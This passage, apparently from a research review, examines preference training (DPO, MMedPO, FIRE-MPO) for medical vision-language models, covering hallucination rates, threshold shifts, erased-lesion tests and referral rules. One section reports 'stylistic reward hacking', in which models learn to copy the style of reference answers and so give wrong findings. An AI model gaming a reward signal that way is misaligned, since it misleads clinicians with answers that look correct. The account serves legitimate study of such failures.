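Zhu and colleagues give "a gallstone in the right lobe of the lung" as an example of a useless false answer. Gallstones don't occur in the lung, so the model can reject it without the image. "Small right pleural effusion" is a realistic error that could cause harm. If the pair with the gallstone answer had a weight of 0.5 and the pair with the effusion answer had a weight of 1.5, the second pair would count three times as much in training. However, the weight applies to the whole answer and doesn't single out "right" as the wrong word.

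On SLAKE's closed questions, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 73.1%, compared with 62.0% for standard DPO. On VQA-RAD's closed questions, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.5%. The gains are useful for an early medical model, particularly on SLAKE.

The results for written reports are much harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues scored reports only by their overlap in wording with the reference. "Small right pleural effusion" shares three of its four words with "Small left pleural effusion", so these scores can't show whether hallucinations became rarer. In the abstract, Zhu and colleagues claim an average improvement of 51.7% over existing methods on reports. On IU-Xray, though, the scores in the paper are only about 12% higher than those of FiSAO, the strongest of the earlier preference methods in the comparison.

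Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference reports produced most of the gain. On IU-Xray it raised the BLEU score, an overlap measure, from 14.6 to 22.8. Adding DPO raised the score to 23.1, and adding MMedPO instead raised it to 24.0. So a large part of what MMedPO taught the original model may have been how radiologists phrase their reports.

The position of the noise also mattered little. Noise on the suspected lesion gave an average score of 59.9 on SLAKE and 47.0 on VQA-RAD, while noise over the whole image gave 58.9 and 46.9. MedKLIP may have marked the wrong region in some images, which would weaken the comparison. The weights mattered somewhat more. With the false answers alone, they raised the average from 55.7 to 57.6 on SLAKE and from 47.2 to 48.7 on VQA-RAD.

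### Learning the style instead of the finding

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem it calls stylistic reward hacking, which can arise when reference answers serve as the preferred ones. References tend to be short and structured, while models write longer explanations. A model can therefore rank most pairs correctly by learning to write like the references, whether or not its findings are right.

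DPO can't prevent it because the margin adds up the log-ratios of all tokens. Suppose the preferred answer is "Small left effusion" and the rejected one is "The image shows a small right effusion", and training lowers only the log-ratio of "The image shows a", by 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. The loss improves as much as in the earlier worked example, but the model is just as likely as before to choose the wrong side.

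In one printed case, the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision was asked whether the costophrenic angles (the corners of the lungs that a small effusion blunts) were preserved. It correctly answered yes and explained what that meant. After DPO, it answered only "No", which was as brief as a reference answer but wrong.

A test on SLAKE's open questions suggests that this problem extends beyond one example. DPO raised accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.8% when reference answers were preferred over the model's own. Accuracy reached 52.4% when both answers in each pair followed the short reference style, and 55.4% when both followed the model's own style. On VQA-RAD, the reference style did better overall (61.2%, against 58.1% for the model's style). It therefore seems important that the two answers share a style, and the best style may depend on the data.

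*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) criticises earlier methods on similar grounds. It argues that important findings in reports are so mixed up with irrelevant variation in wording that DPO applied directly fails to capture the clinical differences.

Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also examined how training changes the probabilities of different words. They compared three models trained from the same starting model with DPO, MMedPO and their own method, FIRE-MPO. They measured the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens in the same IU-Xray reports, and used a program to separate medical tokens, such as findings and locations, from the rest. For each report, they recorded which model had raised the probability of the medical tokens most relative to the starting model, and did the same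 for the other tokens. For versions of the reports with medical errors, they recorded which model had lowered the probability most.

| Reports and tokens | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports, medical tokens | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct reports, other tokens | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| False reports, medical tokens | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| False reports, other tokens | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

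The figures are the shares of reports on which each method came first, so a method with no particular strength would come first on about a third of them. DPO's 14% is not the share of its reward that goes to medical words, and DPO could have a figure that low even if it came a close second on most reports. The false reports came from FIRE-MPO's own training pairs, which may have favoured it. But the pattern is the same for the correct reports, and FIRE-MPO did not come first more often on the other tokens, so it had not simply changed every probability more than the other methods did.

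### Changing only the decisive words

FIRE-MPO builds its pairs from the model's own answers. If an answer is wrong, another model replaces only the false words with facts from the reference. The corrected version becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. If the answer is right, the other model changes a few words to make a plausible false version. The editing model is GPT-4o-mini for questions and Gemini 3 Flash for reports, where it may change at most two or three words per sentence. The ranking loss counts only the words that differ.

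Each pair of answers also comes with a damaged image. A segmentation program, MedSAM3, outlines the region the question is about, and FIRE-MPO adds noise inside the outline. For this image, FIRE-MPO reverses the preference order of the two answers to train the model not to favor the correct answer when the noise hides the evidence.

For the small left effusion, such a pair would look like this:

| Image | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
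|---|---|---|
| Intact X-ray | "Small left pleural effusion" | "Small right pleural effusion" |
| Same X-ray with noise over the effusion | "Small right pleural effusion" | "Small left pleural effusion" |

Only "left" and "right" count in either row. The two parts of the ranking loss are

ranking loss = −ln σ(margin with intact image) − 0.1 × ln σ(margin with noisy image)

Suppose training raises the log-ratio of "left" to +2 and lowers that of "right" to −3 when the X-ray is intact. With β = 0.1, the first margin is 0.5 and the first part of the loss is 0.474. If the model makes the same change with the noisy image, the second margin is −0.5 because the order is reversed, and the total loss is 0.571. If its probabilities for the noisy image don't change, the second margin is 0 and the total loss is 0.543. The loss is therefore lower if the model becomes surer of "left" only when the effusion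 is visible.

The second row of the table is clearly a problem, because the training favours the claim that the effusion is on the right when it is still on the left. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues want the model to hold back when the evidence is missing, and "I cannot tell from this image" would do that much better. The low weight of 0.1 limits the damage. The model could also learn to reverse its answer whenever it detects noise. Adding a copy of the image with noise elsewhere, and keeping "left" as its preferred answer, would discourage this, as the matched edit does in Gurram's test.

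Because only a few words count, the rest of the model's behaviour can drift during training. FIRE-MPO adds a penalty based on the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, calculated token by token and in both directions. The direction used in standard RLHF averages over the tokens that the model in training would write. The opposite direction averages over those that the reference model would write. The two penalize different changes, as an example with two possible tokens shows:

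| Reference model's probabilities | Trained model's probabilities | Penalty averaged over the trained model's tokens | Penalty averaged over the reference model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the trained model almost never writes a word that the reference model might plausibly write. In the second, it often writes a word that the reference model would hardly ever write. According to Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues, the first change leads to repetitive text, while the second can introduce attractive but false terms. FIRE-MPO weights the two penalties equally. Without either penalty, HuatuoGPT-Vision's GREEN score on IU-Xray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4, below the 71.6 it had before preference training.

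The complete method had the best average score on both models in the study. The averages cover closed and open questions from SLAKE and VQA-RAD and three measures of IU-Xray reports.

| Model and measure | Before | DPO | MMedPO | FIRE-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, average | 61.2 | 64.5 | 66.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, average | 63.2 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, GREEN | 71.6 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 80.7 |
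| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, precision of reports | 76.4 | 74.1 | 68.0 | 82.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, recall of reports | 58.5 | 59.3 | 68.5 | 63.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, closed VQA-RAD questions | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 |

FIRE-MPO raised both precision and recall, so caution alone does not explain its better reports. MMedPO had higher recall but lower precision, a trade-off some hospitals might prefer if a missed finding is much worse than a false one. On closed VQA-RAD questions, FIRE-MPO had no advantage over DPO. The answers to these questions are short, so they contain less style for a model to copy.

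Most of the improvement seems to come from the text. RRPO, an earlier method that also rewards only the differing words, already reached an average of 68.2 with HuatuoGPT-Vision. FIRE-MPO reached 69.3 without the noisy images, which added only 0.4 points and slightly lowered the score for reports. Cropping the image instead of adding noise to the lesion reduced the average to 61.7, although random crops had worked best for mDPO on everyday photographs. A crop can remove the lesion from one image and only irrelevant background from another.

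A separate test on SLAKE measured how much the pairs and the loss each contributed. Standard DPO on pairs in the reference style scored 62.0. Switching only to FIRE-MPO's pairs raised this to 64.3, switching only to its loss raised it to 63.8, and using both raised it to 68.1. A developer who can't change the training code could still improve the score somewhat by editing the pairs so that only the medical content differs.

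The quality of the pairs depends on the models that build them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash correct drafts using the radiologist's report, so if that report contains "unchanged", nothing prompts them to delete the word from a draft. MedSAM3 may also fail to outline a rare lesion. The study covers only radiology, and GPT-4o-mini both helped build the training pairs and judged the answers to the questions. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also trained only the language model, not the encoder, so their pairs can't help with an effusion that the encoder doesn't capture.

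## Whether preference training improves sight or makes models claim less

FIRE-MPO raised both the precision and the recall of drafted reports, so preference training doesn't have to work by making a model say less. But one method tested on one collection of reports can't show what such training usually does. The case for relying on it in medicine needs four claims to be true:

1. Models hallucinate less after preference training.
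2. The preferences cause the improvement, rather than the extra training that comes with them.
3. The improvement reflects better discrimination rather than fewer claims.
4. It extends to serious errors and to images from new hospitals.

Showing that the hallucination rate fell supports only the first claim. The rate could also fall because the model had more training on reference answers or because it mentions fewer findings.

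There is good evidence that preference training lowers hallucination rates on everyday photographs. RLHF-V, RLAIF-V and mDPO lowered them, and the four trained models in Lee's comparison of captions also had lower rates. Results for medical images are less consistent.

### Nine variants of DPO against fine-tuning

To separate the effect of preferences from that of extra training, Kim and colleagues compared nine variants of DPO with supervised fine-tuning. They used two medical models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, and drew 10,000 instructions from each model's original training data. Fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the reference answers. Eight of the nine DPO variants used the same references as preferred answers, so they differed from fine-tuning mainly in having something to reject:

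- In two variants, the rejected answer is the reference with errors that GPT-4o has inserted. One of them, Text-Hallu, uses DPO alone, and the other adds a term that directly rewards the reference.
- In two more, the rejected answer is what the model writes when it gets a noisy copy of the image, again with and without the extra term.
- IRPO is the exception. The model writes 20 answers, and the ones closest to and furthest from the reference in wording form the pair.
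- Two variants change only the image, by adding noise to all of it or to the region that matters.
- mDPO and MMedPO change both the answer and the image.

The tests covered three question sets (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA), 164 captions and 1,031 chest X-ray reports. For captions and reports, completeness is how much of the reference the output supports, and contradiction is how much of the reference it contradicts.

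| Model and measure | Before | Fine-tuning | Range of the nine DPO variants | Variants better than fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, accuracy on questions | 38.7% | 41.0% | 39.0–42.0% | 3 |
| LLaVA-Med, completeness of captions | 9.1% | 9.7% | 8.2–12.2% | 7 |
| LLaVA-Med, contradiction in captions | 19.6% | 20.4% | 9.4–21.2% | 7 |
| LLaVA-Med, completeness of reports | 15.8% | 11.0% | 10.8–18.3% | 8 |
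| LLaVA-Med, contradiction in reports | 11.9% | 13.6% | 11.0–13.6% | 9 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, accuracy on questions | 49.1% | 51.9% | 49.6–53.2% | 4 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, completeness of captions | 21.0% | 21.0% | 20.4–23.0% | 5 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, contradiction in captions | 29.6% | 27.2% | 24.7–28.8% | 7 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, completeness of reports | 21.8% | 21.9% | 21.5–22.8% | 8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, contradiction in reports | 23.1% | 22.8% | 21.6–25.1% | 3 |

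Every DPO variant raised accuracy on the questions, but fine-tuning raised it about as much. The best variant beat fine-tuning by only 1.0 point on LLaVA-Med and 1.3 points on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit may come largely from additional training. For comparison, GPT-4.1, a general model from 2025, answered 58.1% of the questions correctly.

The caption results give more support to preference training. Five variants cut LLaVA-Med's contradiction score by 5.6 to 10.2 points, while fine-tuning slightly raised it. Text-Hallu also raised completeness from 9.1% to 12.2%, so it didn't avoid contradictions just by leaving things out. Noise over the whole image gave the lowest contradiction score (9.4%) but also reduced completeness. The effects on HuatuoGPT-Vision were much smaller, and with only 164 captions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

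Variants that helped with captions often harmed reports. Text-Hallu lowered the completeness of LLaVA-Med's reports by 4.8 points, and six other variants also lowered it. The reference answers may be part of the problem, because they came from general medical instructions rather than radiology reports. Fine-tuning on them lowered completeness by 4.9 points, while IRPO, which uses the model's own answers as the preferred ones, raised it by 2.5. But one variant that uses the reference answers as the preferred ones also raised completeness, so they can't be the whole explanation.

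MMedPO lowered completeness from 15.8% to 10.8%, although its original paper showed large gains on radiology reports. In that paper, the model was trained on such reports and scored by overlap in wording, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that developers can't expect a method's published gain to hold with different training data.

Long training also worked less well with DPO than with fine-tuning on LLaVA-Med. After five passes through the data instead of three, all nine DPO versions were at or below the original model's accuracy, while the fine-tuned version was still improving slightly. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such decline. More training therefore doesn't explain all of DPO's effects, but it can easily undo the gain.

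### Severe errors in captions and reports

Averages can hide a change in the kind of error, so Kim and colleagues had two reviewers rate how badly four versions of LLaVA-Med misread the images in 40 captioning cases and 40 report cases. An error was severe if the model clearly misread something essential to the diagnosis, and minor if the mistake would hardly affect the diagnosis.

| Training | Captions: severe | Captions: minor | Captions: none | Reports: severe | Reports: minor | Reports: none |
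|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| Text-Hallu | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| MMedPO | 67.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 2.5% |

With Text-Hallu, the number of captions with a severe error fell from 33 to 20 out of 40. With fine-tuning, it was 34. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, and it is better evidence than the accuracy figures that the preferences themselves matter. The difference on reports is less certain, with 23 severe errors for Text-Hallu and 31 for fine-tuning.

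Kim and colleagues describe the result as merely a shift from severe to minor errors. That seems a little harsh, because the shift is worth having if the ratings are right. But half of the captions and more than half of the reports still had a severe error, so a doctor would have had to check every caption and report against the image.

The types of error changed too. With Text-Hallu, captions that named the wrong kind of image, such as a photograph instead of a microscope slide, fell from 11 to 5, but captions that named the wrong body part rose from 6 to 11. In reports, vague locations such as "right lung" instead of "right lower lobe" rose from 9 to 22. A vague location is less likely to contradict the reference, so a model can reduce its severe errors partly by being less specific. But fine-tuning produced 24 vague locations, so vagueness alone can't explain why Text-Hallu had fewer severe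 errors.

The two reviewers were a doctor in rehabilitation medicine and a medical student, neither of them a radiologist, and they mainly compared the output with reference captions and reports. They agreed closely (a kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement), but both would have missed a mistake in a reference. The models are also old and weak. A current model that starts with far fewer severe errors may gain less, or gain something different.

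### Pairs aimed at specific visual errors

If most errors come from misreading the image, generic preference pairs may train models in the wrong skill. Kim and colleagues therefore built pairs around four basic mistakes: the wrong kind of image, the wrong side or position, the wrong body part, and a location that is too vague.

A program searches each instruction and answer for keywords such as "CT", "lung" or "right". GPT-4o then changes the keyword in the answer, for example from "right" to "left", and keeps everything else the same. For pairs of images, the program looks for another real image that differs in the same respect, such as one with the disease on the left. LLaVA-Med was trained on 10,000 such examples in three ways: with pairs of answers, with pairs of images, and with both.

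| Questions | Before | Fine-tuning | Best earlier DPO variant | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 45.6% |
| Kind of image | 49.8% | 56.2% | 63.6% | 69.4% |
| Side or position | 26.6% | 30.2% | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| Body part | 40.3% | 43.2% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Precise location | 10.0% | 14.2% | 14.9% | 20.9% |

The targeted pairs beat the best earlier variant by 3.6 points overall and did better on all four kinds of question. This suggests that the choice of pairs limited DPO's performance in the disappointing results above.

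This doesn't yet show that the preferences caused the gain, because Kim and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the preferred answers from the targeted data. Those examples all mention a kind of image, a body part or a position, and ordinary fine-tuning on them might also help with questions about the same things. The three ways of training scored within 0.4 points of each other on every kind of question. If training on pairs of images had made the model rely more on what the images show, it should have scored higher than training on pairs of answers. The selection of examples may have mattered more than what differed within each pair.

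The test also covered only short questions, and nobody reviewed captions or reports from the new models. Nearly two-thirds of the answers about side or position were still wrong.

### How much of the gain comes from naming less

More accurate answers to questions are some evidence of better discrimination. A fall in the hallucination rate for captions and reports is much harder to interpret, because a model can also lower it by mentioning less. Lee tested how much of the improvement on everyday photographs the original model could achieve simply by stopping earlier, without preference training.

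At each step, a language model scores every possible next word and the option of ending the text. Lee added a constant to the score for ending the text, which made the original LLaVA-1.5-7B write shorter captions that named fewer objects. Lee chose the constant so that these captions had the same recall as those of a preference-trained model. Any difference in hallucination that remains at equal recall can't be due to naming fewer of the objects in the photographs.

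CHAIR-DPO, which learns from pairs ranked by the CHAIR metric, shows how the calculation works. It lowered CHAIRi, the share of object mentions that are wrong, from 14.4% to 3.9%, or by 10.5 points. When the original model stopped early enough to match its recall of about 65%, its CHAIRi was about 6.3%. Only 2.4 points of the gain remained, so the share that early stopping reproduced was

1 − 2.4 / 10.5 = 77%

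The other models in the table are RLAIF-V; CSR, which scores its own answers partly by image-text similarity; and HA-DPO, which rejects answers with inserted hallucinations. Lee repeated the test on a second set of 500 photographs.

| Model | CHAIRi | Recall | Share of gain from early stopping (first set, second set) | CHAIRi gain left at equal recall (first set, second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
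| Original LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | – | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 61%, 58% | 4.3, 5.0 points |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77%, 61% | 2.4, 4.6 points |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 86%, 74% | 1.3, 2.5 points |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | too uncertain | none measurable |

Coverage fell in all four trained models. For three of them, stopping the original model's output earlier reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIRi. Doing the same on AMBER, another set of photographs, reproduced 64% of the improvement for CHAIR-DPO and all of it for CSR, but only 20% for RLAIF-V, which had lost little coverage there.

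At equal coverage, RLAIF-V still had an advantage of 4 to 5 points over the original model and CHAIR-DPO one of 2 to 5, while CSR's was smaller and of borderline statistical significance. These figures may slightly overstate the advantage, because the original model can do better than it does with early stopping. Asking it to describe the image "briefly" lowered its CHAIRi from 14.4% to 11.5% and reduced recall by only about 1.5 points.

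The trained models' captions are about as long as the original model's, so a comparison at equal length misses most of the effect and attributes at most 24% of the gain to saying less. When Lee also made the trained models write more, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall, because 94% to 96% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's caption for the same photograph named almost half of the objects they had missed. Preference training had therefore suppressed mentions of objects that the original model could identify.

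### Does the remaining gain depend on the image?

A gain at equal coverage could still come from learned habits, such as avoiding the kinds of object that captions often get wrong. To check, Lee measured how preference training had changed the probability of each object word in the original model's captions, first with the right photograph and then with a different one.

With the right photograph, RLAIF-V was less likely than the original model to name both hallucinated objects and real ones, but the reduction was much larger for hallucinated objects (about 1,000-fold) than for real ones (about 15-fold). Most of this gap disappeared when Lee swapped the photograph, so it depended on the image. For CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO, the gap was small and no larger with the right photograph than with the wrong one.

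This is good evidence that one of the four models makes better use of the image when it names objects. The improvement doesn't carry over to POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions about objects. RLAIF-V answered "yes" less often than the original model, and its accuracy was 3.4 to 5.6 points lower. Lee then shifted the original model's threshold for answering "yes" until it did so as often as each trained model. After that, its accuracy differed from that of each trained model by less than 0.8 points. On these questions, preference training had mostly changed the threshold.

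Methods that change how a model generates text, without training it on preferences, have a similar problem. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six such methods on three models. The methods that lowered hallucination rates also reduced recall, visual coverage or detail, and they did not reliably improve fine-grained perception or reasoning.

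Lee recovered some of the lost coverage by adding objects to a trained model's caption if the original model had named them with high confidence. On the second set of photographs, this raised RLAIF-V's recall from about 66% to 79%, close to the original model's 80%. With each object counted once per caption, 21.6% of the objects named in the resulting captions were wrong, compared with 26.9% for the original model. But more than half of the added objects were wrong, so this would be a risky way to restore missing findings to a radiology report.

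Lee's results all come from one base model and concern objects in everyday photographs. A bench left out of a description is usually easy to see in the photograph, whereas a faint lung nodule may be hard to see in a scan. Medical preference training could also increase coverage rather than reduce it, as RRG-DPO raised the recall of reports without lowering their precision.

### Preference training with erased lesions

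Gurram provides a medical test in which the image changes and the question stays the same. He tested frontier models on images with lesions erased, and he also trained small models. Comparing three versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, shows what DPO adds. The first had only ordinary fine-tuning, with no edited images. The second had the same fine-tuning, followed by DPO based on erased lesions. The third had fine-tuning that included images with lesions erased and images edited elsewhere. The figures are averages over three training runs.

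| Training | Correct when the lesion is there | Claims on erased lesions | Claims on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.5% | 67.6% | 35.9% | 0.279 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then DPO | 90.3% | 24.2% | 19.4% | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning with erased lesions | 87.1% | 13.2% | 13.9% | 0.741 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DPO reduced claims on erased lesions by 43 percentage points and sensitivity by only 5. A higher threshold for reporting a lesion probably couldn't do that alone. As a rough check, if the fine-tuned model's scores for images with and without the lesion formed two bell curves of equal width, raising its threshold to match DPO's 24.2% rate of claims on erased lesions would reduce its sensitivity to about 70%, compared with 90.3% for DPO.

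Gurram nevertheless concludes that none of his post-training methods improved discrimination. For DPO, he bases this on a comparison with the model in the last row, which had already learned from erased lesions. On new image collections, the two had similar ESG scores (0.355 with DPO and 0.381 without). The DPO model claimed fewer erased lesions (12.9% instead of 20.0%), but it also found fewer real ones (48.5% instead of 58.7%), which looks like a shift in its threshold for claiming a lesion. The comparison shows that DPO was no better than fine-tuning on similar images, but not that DPO adds nothing to ordinary fine-tuning.

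The results in the table don't settle whether the improvement came from the preferences or the edited images. The images seem to matter more than the form of the loss, because fine-tuning on erased lesions without any preference pairs did at least as well on the main test. More "absent" answers weren't enough on their own, since the model still claimed to see 73.5% of erased lesions when Gurram matched the number of those answers by adding ordinary healthy images. On edits made with software that wasn't used in either model's training, DPO after ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as fine-tuning with erased lesions (0.666 and 0.649), although this comparison used only one training run of each.

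Adding DPO to the model that had already learned from erased lesions did not help. Its ESG rose from 0.735 to 0.753 on the main test, but with unfamiliar editing software, ESG fell from 0.649 to 0.595 and claims on erased lesions rose from 16.3% to 24.4%.

Other additions to the same model mostly moved sensitivity and false claims together:

- A loss that asked for the same answer after an edit elsewhere, and a different one after an erasure, raised sensitivity by 3 points on unfamiliar edits. Claims on erased lesions in the new collections rose by 7.3 points.
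- Training the image encoder as well, at a low learning rate, made the model more cautious. At a higher rate, the model answered from the question alone.
- Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones came closest to an exception. On the new collections, it raised ESG by 0.083 but also raised false claims on healthy images by 5.4 points.
- Training the model to change its answer when another patient's healthy image replaced the original brought no reliable gain. The model could already tell the two apart so easily that the added loss had almost no effect.

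The failed image swap fits with mDPO's results, in which an unrelated image also taught the model less than a crop of the original.

### Using information the model already has

Discrimination can improve without the encoder capturing more of the image, because the model may already contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Gurram looked for this information with linear probes, simple classifiers that take the language model's internal activations as input.

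Before fine-tuning, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B could distinguish images with an erased lesion from images with an intact lesion and an edit just around it, with an AUROC of 0.87. But the model denied that the lesion was present only 2 percentage points more often when it was erased than when it was intact, while the probe's decisions differed by at least 55 points. After fine-tuning on erased lesions, the model's answers differed by 65 points, about as much as the probe's decisions, although the probe's AUROC had risen only to 0.90.

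So the training mostly taught the language model to use information it already had. This improved discrimination, because the answers now separate the two kinds of image better, but it did not improve perception. The trained models still missed 15% to 20% of the real lesions in unedited images, and further training of the language model can't recover a lesion that the encoder doesn't represent.

The comparison of the untrained model's answers used only 54 cases, and Gurram probed the model fine-tuned on erased lesions rather than the one trained with DPO. DPO probably doesn't work very differently, since it also left the encoder unchanged, but nobody has shown this. Fully retraining the encoder might raise the ceiling, but Gurram tried only small adjustments to it.

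### New hospitals and unfamiliar diseases

The new collections in Gurram's study include brain scans, breast ultrasounds, colonoscopies and chest X-rays with collapsed lungs. After ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, the model was right about 90.3% of the lesions in the main test but only 48.5% of those in the new collections. For the model fine-tuned with erased lesions, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 58.7%. Frontier models also did worse on the new images, but Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 74.1%.

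The DPO model was the less cautious of the two small models on the main test, with higher sensitivity and more false claims, but the more cautious one on the new collections. A hospital therefore can't assume that a threshold learned on one set of images will stay the same on its own images.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of new hospitals, because some of the diseases were also new or rare in training. For example, only four training images showed a collapsed lung. Gurram's final model, which had two more stages of fine-tuning and no DPO, detected none of the 48 collapsed lungs in the new collections. An earlier stage had detected 40% of those for which he could recover the full-size X-ray. The validation set had no collapsed lungs, so the usual checks couldn't reveal the loss. Gurram also trained a new model, adding 150 patients with collapsed lungs and 150 without to every stage,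 and it detected 53 of 100 collapsed lungs in other patients.

Preference training could fail in the same way if its pairs mostly reject claims of a rare disease. The average hallucination rate might fall while the model stopped reporting that disease. Kim and colleagues' study can't rule this out for DPO either, since its reports came from a single Boston hospital and its expert review didn't report results by disease.

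### When a higher threshold is worth having

A defender of preference training could reply that it can help hospitals without making a model better at interpreting images. If false claims are frequent and harmful, a model that makes fewer of them is an improvement even if it misses a few more lesions.

We can use Gurram's figures to test this roughly, with the earlier calculation of how many false claims one miss is worth. We assume that 100 of every 1,000 images show a lesion. The second row uses the rate of claims about erased lesions instead of the false-claim rate on healthy images.

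| Comparison | Extra misses | False claims avoided | Worthwhile if a miss costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO added to ordinary fine-tuning, main test | 5 | 149 | 29 false claims |
| DPO model instead of the one fine-tuned with erased lesions, new collections | 10 | 64 | 6 false claims |

Adding DPO to ordinary fine-tuning would be worthwhile for most findings, even some serious ones. The choice in the second row is less clear, and many doctors would reject it for a collapsed lung. If half of the images showed a lesion, the limits would fall to about 3 and 0.7 false claims. The same model could therefore suit screening of healthy people but be a poor choice for an emergency department.

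So the reply is correct that a shift in threshold can have real value, but that doesn't justify advertising the shift as better vision, because a hospital would then have no reason to look for the extra misses. It also matters who chooses the threshold. Gurram's scoring penalizes a miss and a false claim equally, except for critical findings, and he chose those weights himself rather than asking doctors.

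For yes-or-no questions, a hospital could often get a similar effect without preference training by requiring a higher probability before the model answers "yes", as Lee did with POPE. The hospital can easily reverse that change, and it can set different thresholds for a nodule and a collapsed lung. A written report has no such setting for each finding, so training may be the most practical way to make a drafting model more cautious. But training gives every hospital that uses the model the same threshold, and a hospital that finds too many missed lesions can't easily lower it.

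## Other ways to control the errors that remain

A hospital that can't change the threshold a model learned in training can still decide which of the model's answers to treat as final. It can also choose a model that was trained differently or one that marks the image location of each finding it reports.

### Referral and its limit

In referral, the model passes a case to a person instead of reporting a finding as present or absent. Referral needs no retraining and can prevent errors in cases where the model's own signals are weak, but it takes up the doctor's time.

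Gurram proves a limit on what any such rule can do. Let S stand for everything the rule can use, such as the model's scores, its stated confidence or the answers of several models. Then

ESG ≤ TV(S for erased lesions, S for intact lesions with an edit elsewhere)

ESG is the gap from the erasure test, which counts a referral the same way as a denial. TV is the total-variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any set of values. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A fixed rule denies or refers the images whose signals fall in some set, so its ESG is the difference between two probabilities of that set. By definition, that difference can't exceed TV. A rule that chooses some actions at random can't exceed TV either.

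The table shows invented scores for 100 images with an erased lesion and 100 with an intact one.

| Model's score for the lesion | Lesion erased | Lesion intact |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 15 | 30 |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 40 |

Denying or referring everything below 0.50 covers 80% of the erased images and 30% of the intact ones, a gap of 0.50. No rule based on these score bands can do better, because images in the same band look alike to the rule. But referral can still reduce errors:

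| Rule | False claims | Missed lesions | Referred | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim above 0.50, deny below | 20 | 30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same, but refer 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Same, but refer 0.25 to 0.75 | 5 | 10 | 95 | 0.35 |

The last rule cuts the model's errors from 50 to 15, but its ESG is lower and a doctor has to read almost half of the images. Patients benefit only if the doctor reads those images better than the model does, though the doctor at least starts without a wrong suggestion from the model.

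Whether a referral is worthwhile depends on how it is scored. Gurram's scoring gives 1 point for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one. A referral earns 0.5 if there is no lesion and −0.3 if there is one. If the chance of a lesion is p, the expected scores are 3p − 2 for claiming it, 1 − 3p for denying it and 0.5 − 0.8p for referring the case. Referral is best when p is between about 23% and 66%, leaving aside a bonus for marking the lesion's position. For critical findings, where a miss loses 4 points, the lower limit falls to 12%.

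Gurram tried 270 decision rules, some of which also used altered copies of the image or a second model. On images edited with an unfamiliar program, such rules raised the average score from 0.444 to as much as 0.686 by denying or referring more cases. ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.600 without them. The higher score partly reflects how generously the scheme scores referrals. Referring every case scores 0.11 under this scheme, more than some of the medical models in the study, but −0.30 if 0.3 points are deducted for every referral.

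The limit depends on which signals a rule receives. The probes of Qwen3.5-4B found much more information about erased lesions in the model's internal activations than in its answers, so a rule that used the activations could do better. Referral complements preference training, but it can't catch an error that the model makes with full confidence.

### Training on images with the lesion erased

Counterfactual fine-tuning changes the model's signals themselves. It addresses claims that don't depend on the lesion. Gurram used it to turn Qwen3.5-4B into MedScope-4B, with training examples that a program built from experts' outlines of lesions:

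1. The model trains on 16,000 images, including originals, erased lesions, edits elsewhere and lesion-free images. It learns to claim a lesion and mark its position, to deny it, or to ask for a better image.
2. It attempts each case four times and trains on the best successful attempt.
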